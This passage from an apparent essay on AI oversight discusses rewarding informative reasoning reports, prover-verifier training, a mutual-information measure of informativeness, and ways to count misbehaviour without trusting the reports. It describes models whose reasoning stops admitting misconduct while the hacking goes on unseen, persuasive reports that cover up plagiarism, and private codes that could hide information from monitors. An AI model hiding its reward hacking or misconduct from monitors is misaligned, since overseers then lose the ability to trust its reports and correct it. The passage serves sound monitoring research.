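The helpful prover resembles the system that Paul Christiano suggested in 2016, with its answer as the action and its working as the report. Its results show that an operator can gain legibility by giving up some accuracy, and Kim and Lee's suggest that the loss can be close to zero. But both experiments had the correct answer to every training problem, which the overseer of the novel-writing system lacks. They used these answers to distinguish convincing right solutions from convincing wrong ones when assigning rewards.

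Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. This took longer in later rounds, and some verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 training steps, but only because they had learned from earlier failures that the researchers could label as wrong. In a small pilot test, human judges did not benefit significantly. An overseer who can't recognise plagiarism can't label the failures, so rewarding reports for looking informative would push the novel-writing system towards persuasive reports about copied books.

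Google's accidental penalty had a similar result, though the mistake was different. The model's reasoning contained admissions of misconduct, which lowered its reward, as they did for the plagiarist. Training reduced these admissions, but there is no evidence that it reduced the misconduct.

An operator can avoid that mistake by never letting a report lower the score of the action it describes. OpenAI's separate confessions work this way, as does Google's policy of leaving the reasoning alone. Neither makes the report more informative about how the model reached its answer, so Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward that directly. They use mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the model's own output:

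informativeness = average of [ log p(output, given question and reasoning) − log p(output, given question) ]

If the output had a probability of 25% given the question alone and 75% given both the question and the reasoning, the reasoning contributed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The calculation needs no correct answers and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular reader. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and monitoring improved for all three. One of those models had become less informative through training against a monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning.

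However, the measure can't distinguish an honest explanation from a private code that is just as informative about the answer, like the single pixel that let a classifier identify the digit. The improvement in monitoring suggests that the models didn't use such codes in these tests, but stronger training might produce them.

Whichever reward operators use, they need to count misbehaviour without relying on the reports. Google could see that silent hacking had increased because it also looked for hacks in the solutions. Anyone counting only the hacking terms in the reasoning would have seen a 61% fall and thought the penalty was working. For the novel-writing system, the operator could include some tasks where copied passages are easy to trace, and measure how often the report mentions the copying when it occurs.
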